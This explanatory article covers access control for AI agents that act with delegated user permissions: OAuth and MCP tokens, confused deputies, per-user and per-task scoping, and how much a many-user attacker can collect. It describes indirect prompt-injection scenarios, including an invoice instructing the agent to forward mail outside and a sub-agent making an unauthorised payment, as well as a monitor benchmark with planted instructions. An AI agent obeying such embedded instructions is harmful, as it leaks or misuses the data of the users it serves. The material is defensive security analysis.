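# Least privilege for delegated AI agents when many users' access can be harvested

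## How an AI agent comes to act with a user's permissions

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that reads data and calls tools to carry out a user's task. A tool is any function outside the model that the program can invoke, such as a mail search, a database query or a payment. Agents in offices now read mail, files and business records, almost all of which require a user's login. The agent therefore needs permissions, and it usually gets those of the person who gives it the task, so it can open the files that person can open and no others.

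When a program uses a user's access on their behalf and with their permission, security engineers call it delegated access. User scoping limits an agent to what the user who invoked it may access, and task scoping limits it further to what the current task needs. The standards in common use support user scoping well but task scoping poorly, and following a single request from end to end shows why.

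### One request, followed to the mail server

Suppose Ana, who works in a company's accounts department, types "summarise this week's invoices" into such an agent. The agent sends its tool calls to a tool server, which turns them into requests the mail system accepts. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. At each step between Ana and the mail system, the caller presents a different credential.

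| Hop | Credential the caller presents | What the receiver can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's browser to the agent | Her login session with the agent's vendor | That the request comes from Ana's account |
| The language model to the program around it | None; the model only writes out a proposed tool call | That the call has a valid form |
| The agent to the tool server | An access token meant for that tool server | That Ana approved this agent for this kind of access |
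| The tool server to the server that issues tokens | The token it has just received, plus its own identity | Who is asking, and for whom |
| The tool server to the mail server | A fresh access token meant for the mail server | Ana's identity, the permission, and sometimes the name of the service acting for her |

The language model needs no access token. It receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured call, which the surrounding program executes using a token it has stored. The mail server returns the messages, the program passes their text to the model, and the model writes the summary or proposes another call. The model therefore chooses the action, the program holds the token, and the authority belongs to Ana. Surapani and colleagues point out that this separation strains the assumptions of classical access control. The mail server has to decide whether to allow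 a request without seeing most of what led to it.

### Consent, scopes and tokens

The tokens in the table come from OAuth, the standard by which a user lets an app access an account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords. The app had to store the password, typically in clear text. It got broad access, and the user couldn't limit how long the access lasted or which data it covered. The user could cut off an app only by changing the password, which cut off all the other apps too. Anyone who broke into one of the apps got the password and all the data it protected.

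OAuth puts an authorization server between the app and the account. This server checks who the user is, asks for her approval, and issues tokens. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes how a desktop assistant first connects to a company file store under the July 2026 revision of MCP, and Ana's agent would follow the same steps. The agent sends the tool server a request without a credential. The tool server refuses it and returns a link to a document that names the authorization server it trusts. The agent sends Ana's browser to that authorization server. She logs in on the server's own page, which is the only place she types her password, then reads a list of the access the agent is requesting and approves it. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. This is a credential, usually short-lived, that an app presents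 to read or change data.

The list of permissions attached to such a grant is its scope. Scopes are coarse: an agent can ask to read Ana's mail, but ordinary scopes don't let it ask for only this week's invoices. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "files.read" leaves out the task's purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients and when the task ends. A later extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an app attach structured details of a single transaction, but a person or program still has to translate Ana's instruction into those details.

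The user also consents only once. Dissanayaka observes that the agent may act hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured when approving access. If a call needs more access than the token covers, an MCP server rejects it and names the missing scope, and the agent requests a new approval. But a call within the old scope triggers no such check, however far it strays from what Ana had in mind.

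Access tokens expire. To spare the user a new approval every hour or so, the authorization server can also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the app exchanges for new access tokens. The app sends refresh tokens only to the authorization server, never to the servers that hold the data. Microsoft's consent page describes this permission as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". Microsoft notes that this line currently appears on all consent pages, even when the app will get no refresh token, so users cannot tell from the page whether the app will get one. Agents will probably make such long-lived grants more common because they can keep working across several systems long after the user's initial interaction (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). During that time, the vendor has to keep its users' tokens in a token store.

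The token store is sensitive because it ordinarily holds bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without proving that it also holds a cryptographic key. According to the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an attacker with stored tokens can therefore make requests that "appear legitimate to resource servers". MCP requires each token to name the one server that may accept it. This stops a rogue server from replaying Ana's token somewhere else, but it doesn't stop a thief who copies the token out of storage from presenting it at the server it names. Tokens that work only together with a private key make replay harder, but, as Surapani and colleagues add, they are not evidence of why the model chose the call.

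### Carrying the user's identity to the next service

The tool server now has to reach the mail server. MCP forbids it from forwarding Ana's token, because every service along the chain could then reuse that token. The tool server must instead get its own credential for the mail server. If it logs in under its own account, the request no longer carries Ana's identity and is no longer limited by her permissions. The ban on forwarding therefore does not by itself keep an agent within its user's rights.

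*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a service can exchange a token it has received for a new one to use with another service, such as a mail server. It sends the received token to the authorization server, identifies itself, and names the mail server as the destination. The authorization server checks all this and returns the new token, which can have a narrower scope than the old one. In the standard's worked example, the new token lasts one minute.

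The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it names only Ana, and the mail server treats the caller as Ana. Under delegation, it names Ana as the subject and adds an "act" (for "actor") field that identifies the service acting for her. If that service calls another, the fields nest, and the token carries a history of everyone who has acted. Under the standard, receivers are to treat the earlier actors as information only and not use them in access decisions. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal for a further standard, points out that existing specifications still define no consistent way to represent such relationships across token formats.

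Jones and colleagues warn that if an authorization server does not require callers to identify themselves during token exchange, anyone who holds a stolen token can trade it for others.

### Least privilege

This narrowing follows the principle of least privilege, which is more than three decades older than OAuth. Saltzer and Schroeder included it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as one of eight design principles for systems that several people share. It requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know". They also wrote that the eight principles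 are not absolute rules and serve best as warnings, so a violation is a reason to review the design carefully.

Under least privilege, how much access an agent should have depends on how broadly its job is defined. If the job is to help Ana with her mail, access to her whole mailbox satisfies the principle. If it is to summarise this week's invoices, the agent should not be able to reach her correspondence with a lawyer from two years ago. User scoping relies on the broad definition, whereas Surapani and colleagues use the narrow one and would apply least privilege at several levels: which tools the agent has at all, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the call may contain, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. They say developers tend not to do this because agents are valuable for their flexibility, which tempts people to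 hand over a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Least privilege concerns how much authority a program holds, but a program can also use the wrong party's authority. The classic case comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

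Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records, which were lost.

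Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. The obvious patches also fail. The compiler cannot reject file names in other directories, because people have good reasons to send output there. It cannot reject everything in SYSX, because some users may legitimately write to that directory. Banning only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to add every new one to a list of banned files. The rules for opening a file had also grown until Hardy needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write them down.

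The confusion arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources. It was supposed to use its licence to write the statistics and the invoking user's authority to write the debugging output. It could not specify which authority it was using, so the operating system accepted either. When the user named the file, the compiler's licence gave it permission to write there. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them.

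Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing which of its two authorities to use when it asked for a file. A request for BILL under the user's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. Under that scheme, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to BILL cannot supply one for it.

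### Service accounts and the intersection rule

An agent can repeat Tymshare's mistake exactly if it runs under a service account with broad access. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, and OAuth lets an app obtain a token with its own credentials, without involving a user. *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026), from WorkOS, a company that sells login and permission software, gives the example of a payroll agent that can read everyone's compensation records. The agent will correctly answer each employee's question about her own salary, but it will also answer questions about a colleague's if someone asks in the right way. The service account also keeps all its access when the company demotes or dismisses the person asking.

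Microsoft illustrates the difference between delegated and application permissions with Files.Read.All, which exists in both versions. The delegated version lets an app acting for a user named Tom read the files Tom can already open, whether he owns them or somebody shared them with him or his team. The application version, used with no user signed in, lets the app read every file in the organisation. Users can generally approve the delegated version for their own data, but only an administrator can approve the application version.

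The rule for the delegated version is an intersection. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* defines an app's effective permissions as the "least privileged intersection" of what the app has received through consent and what the signed-in user may do. Write *U* for the set of actions open to the user and *A* for the set open to the agent. The effective permission *E* is then

*E* = *U* ∩ *A*

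WorkOS gives the example of a support agent that may read tickets, update tickets and read customer data. The user it works for may read tickets, delete records, export data and act as an administrator. Reading tickets is the only permission they share, so it is all the agent can do for this user.

Since *E* lies inside *U*, no user gains extra access by going through the agent, however large *A* is. Under this rule, an employee who may see one salary record can get only that record from the payroll agent. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* makes the same point about an app with permission to update every profile in a company. Running the app does not let people edit each other's profiles. Since *E* also lies inside *A*, an engineer who can delete a production database can use an assistant that lacks that permission.

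The rule would have protected the billing file from Hardy's compiler, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its own statistics unless the user happened to have permission to write to STAT. Hardy foresaw this and reminded anyone who wanted to solve the problem without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Similarly, agents that keep logs, a shared search index or a memory of earlier conversations tend to hold some authority of their own because they need it for these tasks. Microsoft wrote in July 2026 that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a delegated user's scope, or a mix of the two. When it is a mix, the rule describes only part of what the agent can do.

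### An instruction hidden in an invoice

Suppose that one of this week's invoices comes from an attacker and contains an instruction for any software reading it to send other messages from the mailbox to an outside address. If Ana's agent follows the instruction, this is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The model receives Ana's request and the invoice's text in one context, where nothing reliably separates them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes defences that mark some text as data and some as instruction as attempts to overlay a distinction on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two".

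Ana's login session is valid, and the agent's token is genuine, current and meant for this tool server. Ana may read her own mail and send mail to anyone, and she has approved the agent for both. The action is in both *U* and *A*, and hence in *E*, so the mail server carries it out. Every access check has worked as intended. The formula includes the user and the agent, but not whoever wrote the text that prompted the call. In Surapani and colleagues' analysis, the boundary between data and instructions failed: the agent had permission to read the invoice but not to follow instructions in it.

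Here an outsider with no account acts with the user's authority, whereas at Tymshare a user acted with the program's. Surapani and colleagues also trace a variant in which the user has authorised only reading. The main agent passes the hidden request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. A payment tool then receives a valid credential and makes the payment, which a narrower token would have prevented.

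WorkOS calls the intersection rule the primary defence against this kind of attack. That is right when the agent's role leaves out something the attacker needs. For example, an agent that can read mail but has no sink (a destination to which it can send data) is of little use for stealing data. But many people want an agent that can both read and send things, and the rule permits that combination, which is also what the attacker needs.

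Hardy's remedy does not transfer easily either. The compiler's programmers knew on whose behalf each part of their code acted. A model chooses its next call from a context that mixes the words of user, vendor and attacker, so there is no obvious point at which to switch from one party's authority to another's. The NCSC calls this an "inherently confusable deputy", and The Record reports its view that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove, so organisations have to manage it through careful design and perhaps by limiting what they use the models for. Surapani and colleagues argue that the amount of harm then depends on what authority the agent can use when it is compromised, not on how sophisticated the prompt is.

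### From one user to many

The main argument for user scoping is that an attacker who misleads one user's agent gets at most what that user can reach, whereas the same trick against an agent on a broad service account may expose what every user can reach. But the attacker can also target more than one user. A clerk, a salesman and a lawyer can each reach only some of the company's records, but an attacker who exploits the access of all three can combine what they reach. How far does a per-user limit contain harm when an attacker can collect from many users, one session or one stolen token at a time?

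Saltzer and Schroeder had a principle that bears on this as well. They called it least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that several users share and depend on, because every shared piece is a potential path for information between them. User scoping divides up the permissions but leaves a good deal of machinery in common, and most of the routes to many users at once run through it:

- A thief who copies a vendor's token store can present each token in it as the user who granted it.
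- An attacker can plant instructions in one shared document, web page or knowledge base, and every agent that later reads the item may follow them with the rights of whoever invoked it.
- The maker of a malicious tool can write its description so as to mislead every agent that loads it.
- An agent that keeps one memory for several people can carry text from one person's session into another's, whether that text is private data or a hidden instruction.
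- A thief who steals login sessions from users' browsers or computers can give each victim's agent orders as though the victim had typed them.

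## Theory: what a per-user limit guarantees and what many users add up to

The loss of Tymshare's billing file is an example of a confused deputy. Later papers have turned the example into formal conditions, which can be used to check exactly which attacks user scoping prevents.

### The confused deputy as a formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, represent a system's permissions as a graph. Its nodes are users, agents, files, databases and anything else that can supply information. An edge (*s*₁, *s*₂) means that *s*₁ may access or influence *s*₂, and *R* is the set of all the edges. Suppose a logged-in user gives an agent a request, and the agent's next action accesses some resource, the target. The agent is a confused deputy if

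(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*

That is, the agent has a right to the target and the user doesn't. The payroll agent that tells one employee a colleague's salary meets this condition.

This condition compares only permissions. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) adds a causal requirement that the user send a request and the deputy perform the act because of it. Both versions cover the overwriting of BILL. Taken literally, they also cover the compiler's writing of statistics to STAT, which the engineers intended. The compiler's users had no right to write to STAT, but the compiler did, and running it caused the write. So neither condition distinguishes a program that misuses its own authority from one that uses it properly.

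Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), had earlier given what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. Their definition leaves some room for intent, because a program can mark code that is meant to act on another party's behalf, and marked code does not count as a source of attacks.

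Rajani and colleagues also proved a result that weakens Hardy's case for capabilities. Capabilities prevent many attacks in which the attacker explicitly names the thing to overwrite, as Tymshare's user did, but not every attack in which the attacker only influences what the deputy does with references it already holds. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs that prevent these attacks too, but the restrictions made their small test language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where each value came from worked with fewer restrictions. Language models are open to this kind of influence, which is another reason to doubt that capabilities would be enough for agents.

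How to classify the attack through Ana's invoice depends on who counts as the user. If Ana is the user, the condition of Siu and colleagues does not hold when the hidden instruction makes her agent forward messages, because she may read her own mail and send it anywhere. They classify the attack as indirect prompt injection, meaning that the instruction came from a source that had not logged in and the action does not serve the user's task. But if the invoice's sender is the user, the attack meets the definition from *Proof-of-Continuity*, because the sender has no right to Ana's mailbox, the agent does, and the agent carried out the sender's request. Surapani and colleagues point out that this requester is hard to see because the hostile request arrives as text in a document, email or tool response, whereas Tymshare's user gave the compiler an explicit command.

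User scoping therefore removes one of these two confusions. Under the intersection rule, the agent can never satisfy the first condition on Ana's behalf, but it can still serve a stranger whose text reaches it.

### What one session can reach

Write *A*(*u*) for the access set of user *u*, meaning all the records that *u* may read. (In the intersection rule this was *U*; here it counts records and carries the user's name.) User scoping guarantees that

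records reached in a session of *u* ⊆ *A*(*u*)

The guarantee holds however the model behaves. An attacker who dictated every word of the model's output still could not obtain a message that Ana cannot open. The threat model in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats every agent's model as untrusted and possibly under an adversary's full control. It assumes that the systems that verify identity, issue tokens and enforce access policy work correctly, and the guarantee fails if one of them does not.

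A file that a colleague shares with Ana becomes part of *A*(Ana), so sharing does not change the guarantee for a single session. Sharing matters much more when an attacker has several users' access, as the arithmetic below shows.

When an agent passes work to another agent, the limit must still apply. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) uses *C*₀ for the authority a request starts with and requires every later step to work within a subset of *C*₀. A service further down the chain may not use a privilege outside *C*₀ for that request, even if the service itself holds that privilege. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a design that passes the user's scope and budgets from one agent to the next, restricting them along the way, and proves that the design has a property called Blast Radius Monotonicity.

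Without such a rule, the second agent can undo the limits the first one respected for Ana, as with the finance sub-agent that never received the read-only limit. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are especially prone to accepting such requests because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The same paper notes that when someone revokes a permission during a long task, the change has to interrupt the agents already running. *A*(*u*) must therefore mean what the user may read now, rather than what she could read when the task began.

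The guarantee also doesn't cover where the data goes after the agent has read it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that cannot see what data is sent, or how much, cannot stop leaks through a sink that the agent is allowed to use and an outsider can observe. A misled agent with such a sink can leak everything in *A*(*u*), so the size of *A*(*u*) is the worst-case loss for one user.

### Adding up many users

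Let *K* be the set of compromised users, those whose agents, sessions or tokens an attacker has managed to use. Total exposure is the union of their access sets:

*T* = ⋃ *A*(*u*), taken over every *u* in *K*

A union counts each record once. If Ana and her colleague Ben can both read the holiday calendar, an attacker who has compromised both still has only one calendar. Each further victim adds only the records that the earlier ones could not reach.

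Now suppose that over some period, say a year, the attacker compromises each user with probability *p*, and that one user's fate has no bearing on another's. Take a record that *n* users can read. The attacker misses it only if all *n* of them escape, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The attacker therefore obtains the record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Adding this up over all the records gives the expected size of *T*. If some users are easier to compromise than others, the product of each reader's probability of not being compromised replaces (1 − *p*)^*n*.

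When *np* is small, the chance that a file leaks is roughly *np*, so a file with five readers is nearly five times as likely to leak as a file with one. At *p* = 1%, a file with 69 readers is slightly more likely to leak than not.

### An imaginary firm

A made-up firm, with numbers chosen only to illustrate the formula, has 1,000 staff in 50 teams of 20. Each person has 1,000 private records, each team shares 2,000, and everyone can read a further 10,000. One user can therefore access 1,000 + 2,000 + 10,000 = 13,000 of the firm's 1,110,000 records, or 1.2%, while a service account with full access can access all of them.

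With *p* = 1%, the expected exposure is as follows.

| Kind of record | Records in the firm | Readers of each | Chance that the attacker gets it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Team | 100,000 | 20 | 18.2% | 18,200 |
| Company-wide | 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 10,000 |
| All | 1,110,000 | | | about 38,200 |

On average the attacker compromises ten people. Their access sets would total 130,000 records if none overlapped, but the attacker gets far fewer because all ten people can read the same company-wide records. The attacker gets those records from the first victim, and the other nine add only their private and team records. Team records are the largest part of the loss, even though the firm has ten times as many private records, because each team record can leak through any of twenty people.

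User scoping reduces the expected loss by a factor of 29 compared with an agent that serves the same 1,000 people from a service account. If an attacker has the same 1% chance of misleading any one person's session, the chance that at least one session is misled is 99.996%. A single misled session can expose everything the service account can reach, so the expected loss is almost all of the 1,110,000 records. With user scoping, it is 38,200. This reduction is large, but smaller than the factor of 85 suggested by comparing one user's reach with the service account's.

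The calculation assumes that the attacker takes everything a compromised user can read, that every user is equally vulnerable, and that the access checks work. It also treats all records as equally valuable, so a firm that cares much more about its private records than its company-wide notices should look at the rows separately.

### One failure that reaches everyone

Suppose instead that nobody misleads individual sessions, but there is a 1% chance that a thief copies the agent vendor's token store, which holds usable tokens for all 1,000 staff. In this correlated compromise, each user still has a 1% chance of being a victim. Each record also has a 1% chance of leaking, however many users can read it. The expected loss is 1% of 1,110,000 records, or 11,100.

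That is less than a third of the 38,200 expected from independent compromises. When all the readers of a file are compromised together or not at all, a file with twenty readers is no more likely to be stolen than a file with one. But the average doesn't show how much the firm could lose in a particular year. Under correlation, it has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing everything. Under independence, it almost certainly loses something, but in more than 99.8% of cases the attacker compromises no more than 20 people and gets at most 70,000 records. The chance that separate attacks compromise everyone at the firm is 1 in 10 to the power of 2,000.

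User scoping does not reduce the loss in a year when a thief steals every user's token. Together, the narrow tokens give the thief the same access as one broad service account, at least for records that some employee can read.

A real firm will usually face both risks. At the probabilities given above, the combined expected loss is about 48,900 records. Theft of the token store would account for more than half of the total if its probability rose above roughly 3.3%.

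Many cases fall in between. An attacker's instruction in a shared document may reach only one department's agents. A compromised agent that can write to a shared file may raise the chance that the agents of its user's colleagues are compromised too. In both cases the compromises come in clusters, so neither the independent formula nor the all-or-nothing case describes them well.

### Narrowing each session to its task

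Task scoping reduces what each session can read. Suppose the imaginary firm limits every session to a random 2% of what its user can read, or 260 records, and the attacker gets one session from each compromised user. A given reader now exposes a given record with probability 1% × 2% = 0.02%. With *p* = 0.0002, the formula gives 200 private records, 400 team records and 1,800 company-wide ones. The total is about 2,400, down from 38,200.

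Total exposure falls about sixteenfold, although each session's access shrinks fiftyfold. The number of exposed private records falls by the full fiftyfold, from 10,000 to 200. For company-wide records, the number falls less than sixfold because different sessions now reach different records, so a thief who collects ten sessions gets ten mostly distinct samples.

These results depend heavily on the assumption of randomness. Real tasks concentrate on recent and popular files, so different users' sessions would overlap more and the thief would collect fewer distinct company-wide records. But an attacker who can influence which documents the agent looks up may obtain the most valuable 2%. The assumption of one session per user matters too. If a hidden instruction stays in Ana's mailbox and takes effect in session after session, each with a new random 2% of her records, the attacker will have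 about half of them after 35 sessions and 87% after 100.

A stolen token can bypass task scoping. Suppose the program around the model enforces the 2% limit by filtering tool calls, but the token it holds has the ordinary broad scope. A thief who presents this bearer token directly to the mail and file servers bypasses the filter. Those servers check the user's rights and the token's scope, neither of which is limited to the task, so the thief gets 13,000 records per user instead of 260. If each user's token has a 1% chance of being stolen, the expected loss is again 38,200.

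To keep the gain, the firm has to write the limit into the token or have the data servers enforce it. Even a narrow access token helps little if the thief can also use a refresh token that still represents the broad grant. One goal of *Delegation Without Trust* is that a stolen credential should work only in the program that received it. That would stop a thief who copies tokens to another machine, but the paper warns that the protection is only as strong as the system's proof of which program is calling.

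### What two users reveal together

So far the attacker's gain has been a set of records. But an attacker can also combine the stolen records to work out facts that none of them contains (inference by combination).

Suppose Ana can see that a ten-person sales team earns a total of 800,000 a year. Nine of the ten work on a project Ben runs, and his budget shows that their pay totals 730,000. Neither Ana nor Ben may look up individual salaries. An attacker who has compromised both subtracts one figure from the other and learns that the tenth person earns 70,000. That salary is in neither *A*(Ana) nor *A*(Ben), so it isn't in their union. Total exposure counts what the attacker has taken, so it can understate what the attacker knows.

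The subtraction is a simple form of an attack that *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) analysed for statistical databases, which give out counts and totals but are meant to keep individual records secret. To protect those records, a database must refuse questions about very small groups and about groups that include nearly everyone, since subtracting a nearly complete group's total from the overall total gives the total for the few people left out. With *N* records and a threshold *k*, the database answers only when a group has between *k* and *N* − *k* members.

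Their example is an invented college with records on twelve people and *k* = 2. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so a direct question about female computer science professors gets no answer. The questioner asks instead for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000, and then for the total salary of all women except computer science professors, which is $75,000. Dodd earns the difference, $15,000. The second group is called a tracker. The questioner builds it by splitting the target's description into two parts ("female" and "computer science professor") and asking about people who fit the first but not the second.

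That tracker works only for Dodd, but Denning and colleagues also showed how to build a general tracker that works for anybody in the database. Any group with between 2*k* and *N* − 2*k* members can serve as one, such as the men in the college. To find Dodd's salary, the questioner asks for the total salary of all men plus Dodd, which is $119,000, and of all women plus Dodd, which is $90,000 because she is already one of the women. Together these totals count everyone once and Dodd a second time, so subtracting the college's total of $194,000 leaves her salary, $15,000. Denning and colleagues proved that a database has a general tracker whenever it has at least 4*k* records that fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes, and concluded that almost all databases have one. Raising *k* enough to prevent the attack would make the database useless for statistics.

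Their questioner is one person, so all the suspicious questions are in principle in one history, whereas Ana and Ben ask only one question each. Both have permission to see their totals, and both groups are a reasonable size. Checking one user at a time therefore gives no reason to refuse either question, even with a full record of what that user has asked.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) explained in *Secure Databases* why access control is the wrong tool for this. It checks each access separately and keeps no record of the information already released, but whether an answer is safe depends on what the questioner already knows. They define a compromise as a user knowing anything that user is not permitted to know.

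In an example from Dobkin and colleagues, nine donors have given money to political parties, and the database releases only totals for groups of three, broken down by industry, by party, by region and by how much favour the government has shown the donor. A user with all twelve totals can calculate every donation exactly. Dobkin and colleagues gave all twelve to one user, but suppose that four managers each receive one of the four breakdowns. No single manager can work out any donation. Solving the equations shows that a thief who has compromised any three of their accounts can't either. Compromising the fourth account reveals all nine donations, so the harm from losing one account depends on which others have also been compromised.

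Newer theory for agents doesn't yet fill this gap. Siu and colleagues' data isolation rule forbids an agent from passing information from one source to a destination that has no right to it. The rule would stop an agent from telling Ben something from Ana's private session, but not the thief, who does the subtraction elsewhere. They acknowledge that their framework concerns one agent acting for one user and doesn't fully address agents that serve several people with different rights.

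### Access rules with a memory

If safety depends on what someone already knows, an access rule can take into account what they have already accessed. The best-known model of this kind, from Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), formalises the financial practice of barring an analyst who has seen one client's secrets from advising that client's competitor.

Their model groups files by company and companies by line of business, and treats each line of business as a conflict-of-interest class. The system keeps a table with a row for every user and a column for every file, and marks a cell when that user first opens that file. An analyst may open a file if they have already opened one from the same company, or if they have opened none in that company's class. A new analyst can therefore start with any file. An analyst who opens a file on Oil Company A can still open files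 on Bank A, since banks and oil companies do not compete, but can no longer open files on Oil Company B.

An ordinary permission list cannot express a rule that depends on what someone has already opened. Brewer and Nash imagine a manager who wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's client. Whether that is safe depends on which files the analyst has already opened, but the list shows only which ones the analyst may open.

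The model also prevents one kind of leak between users. An analyst with access to Oil Company A and Bank A could copy oil data into the bank's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B might read it. A second rule blocks this by forbidding anyone to write to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential ones. The system must also keep a single access history for each person. If it kept a separate history for each combination of user and program, anyone could see both oil companies by opening them in different programs. If an agent started every session with a blank record, a user could do the same by opening them in different sessions.

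Colluding accounts defeat the scheme because each has its own wall. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) describes the aim as preventing conflicts of interest for individual consultants. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in a class to cover them all. Likewise, a thief needs at least five accounts to collect a class of five companies, and five are enough if each has chosen a different company. Without the rule, one account would be enough. But the rule assumes that a person's only relevant knowledge is what that person has opened on the system. If one thief is using all five accounts, the table still shows five analysts who have each followed the rule.

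Muruaga's design checks every agent request against what has already happened in the session. It can then refuse an action that is harmless alone but forbidden in combination with earlier ones, provided that someone has listed all the forbidden combinations and the system admits requests one at a time. Ana's session and Ben's would still have separate histories.

The alternative is to pool all users' histories. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), Denning and Schlorer describe an "audit expert", developed by Chin and Ozsoyoglu, that records every total the database has released as a row in a matrix with one column per person. Before answering, it checks whether combining the new total with old ones by addition or subtraction would isolate one person. It detects exact disclosure but not close estimates. The computation grows with the square of the number of people, so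 Denning and Schlorer thought the method might be practical for small databases.

With a pooled history, such a system would catch Ana and Ben by refusing whichever of them asked second. That person might be an honest manager looking at his own budget.

### The numbers a model cannot supply

The formulas turn *p*, *n* and the correlation between users into an expected loss, but they don't provide any of the three.

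The loss depends heavily on *p*. In the imaginary firm with user scoping alone and independent compromises, the loss is about 9,300 records at *p* = 0.1%, 38,200 at 1% and 197,800 at 10%. The true value of *p* depends on the attack, the product and the person. For example, a recruiter who opens documents from strangers all day is easier to reach than an engineer who never does. Reports of real harvests can give the number of victims, but estimating *p* also requires the number of people the attacker targeted.

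A firm can at least count *n* in its own permission system. If the imaginary firm opened all its team records to all staff, the expected loss at *p* = 1% would rise from 38,200 to about 120,000, even with the same agent and attacker. Real sharing varies more than three fixed group sizes suggest, and a few very widely shared folders can account for most of the expected loss.

The correlation is the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on systems that users have in common, such as a vendor's token store, a shared index or a popular tool. Failures of these systems are rare and large, so a firm whose token store has never been breached has almost no data of its own on how likely a breach is.

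## Experiments on narrowing one agent's permissions

For the imaginary firm, limiting each session to 2% of what its user could read cut the expected loss about sixteenfold. That calculation assumed that software can work out what a task needs and restrict an agent to it without blocking legitimate work. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly by planting a hostile instruction in a single agent's workflow and comparing the results under looser and tighter permissions.

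### A grant that can only shrink

*DelegateGuard* describes a monitor that stands between a group of agents and every place they can send data. Each agent works under a grant with seven fields. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a second agent.

| Field | What it records | Main agent's grant | Formatting agent's grant |
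|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The agent that may use the grant | Main agent | Formatting agent |
| Purpose | What the agent may use the data for | Summarise the contract | Format that summary |
| Labels | The kinds of data it may move | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text |
| Operations | What it may do with the data | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
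| Sinks | Where it may send the data | The reply to the user, internal systems | The reply to the user |
| Depth | How many more times agents may pass the authority on | At least one | Lower than the main agent's |
| Revoked | Whether someone has cancelled the grant | No | No |

A trusted program outside the language model writes the first grant from the user's task. An agent can then pass on authority only by creating a child grant, which may contain only permissions that its parent has. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant descended from it. This matters because agents often work from queues, so the formatting agent may start its job after the user has cancelled the whole task.

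Suppose the contract contains a hidden instruction to send its restrictive covenants to an outside web address, and the formatting agent tries to comply. The monitor blocks the transmission because the address is not among the agent's sinks. It also blocks the agent from creating a helper with permission to use the address. If the agent acts after the user has cancelled the task, its grant is no longer valid. These protections do not depend on the model recognising the instruction as hostile, and the user still receives the summary.

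### What the monitor stopped

The benchmark has five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising contracts, reviewing code and updating customer records. In each, the attacker plants an instruction in one of three places (a tool's output, a shared memory or a message from another agent) and aims for one of three violations (sending data outside, widening an agent's authority or acting after revocation). Each of the resulting 45 attacked cases has a harmless counterpart, so a monitor that blocked everything would fail half the test.

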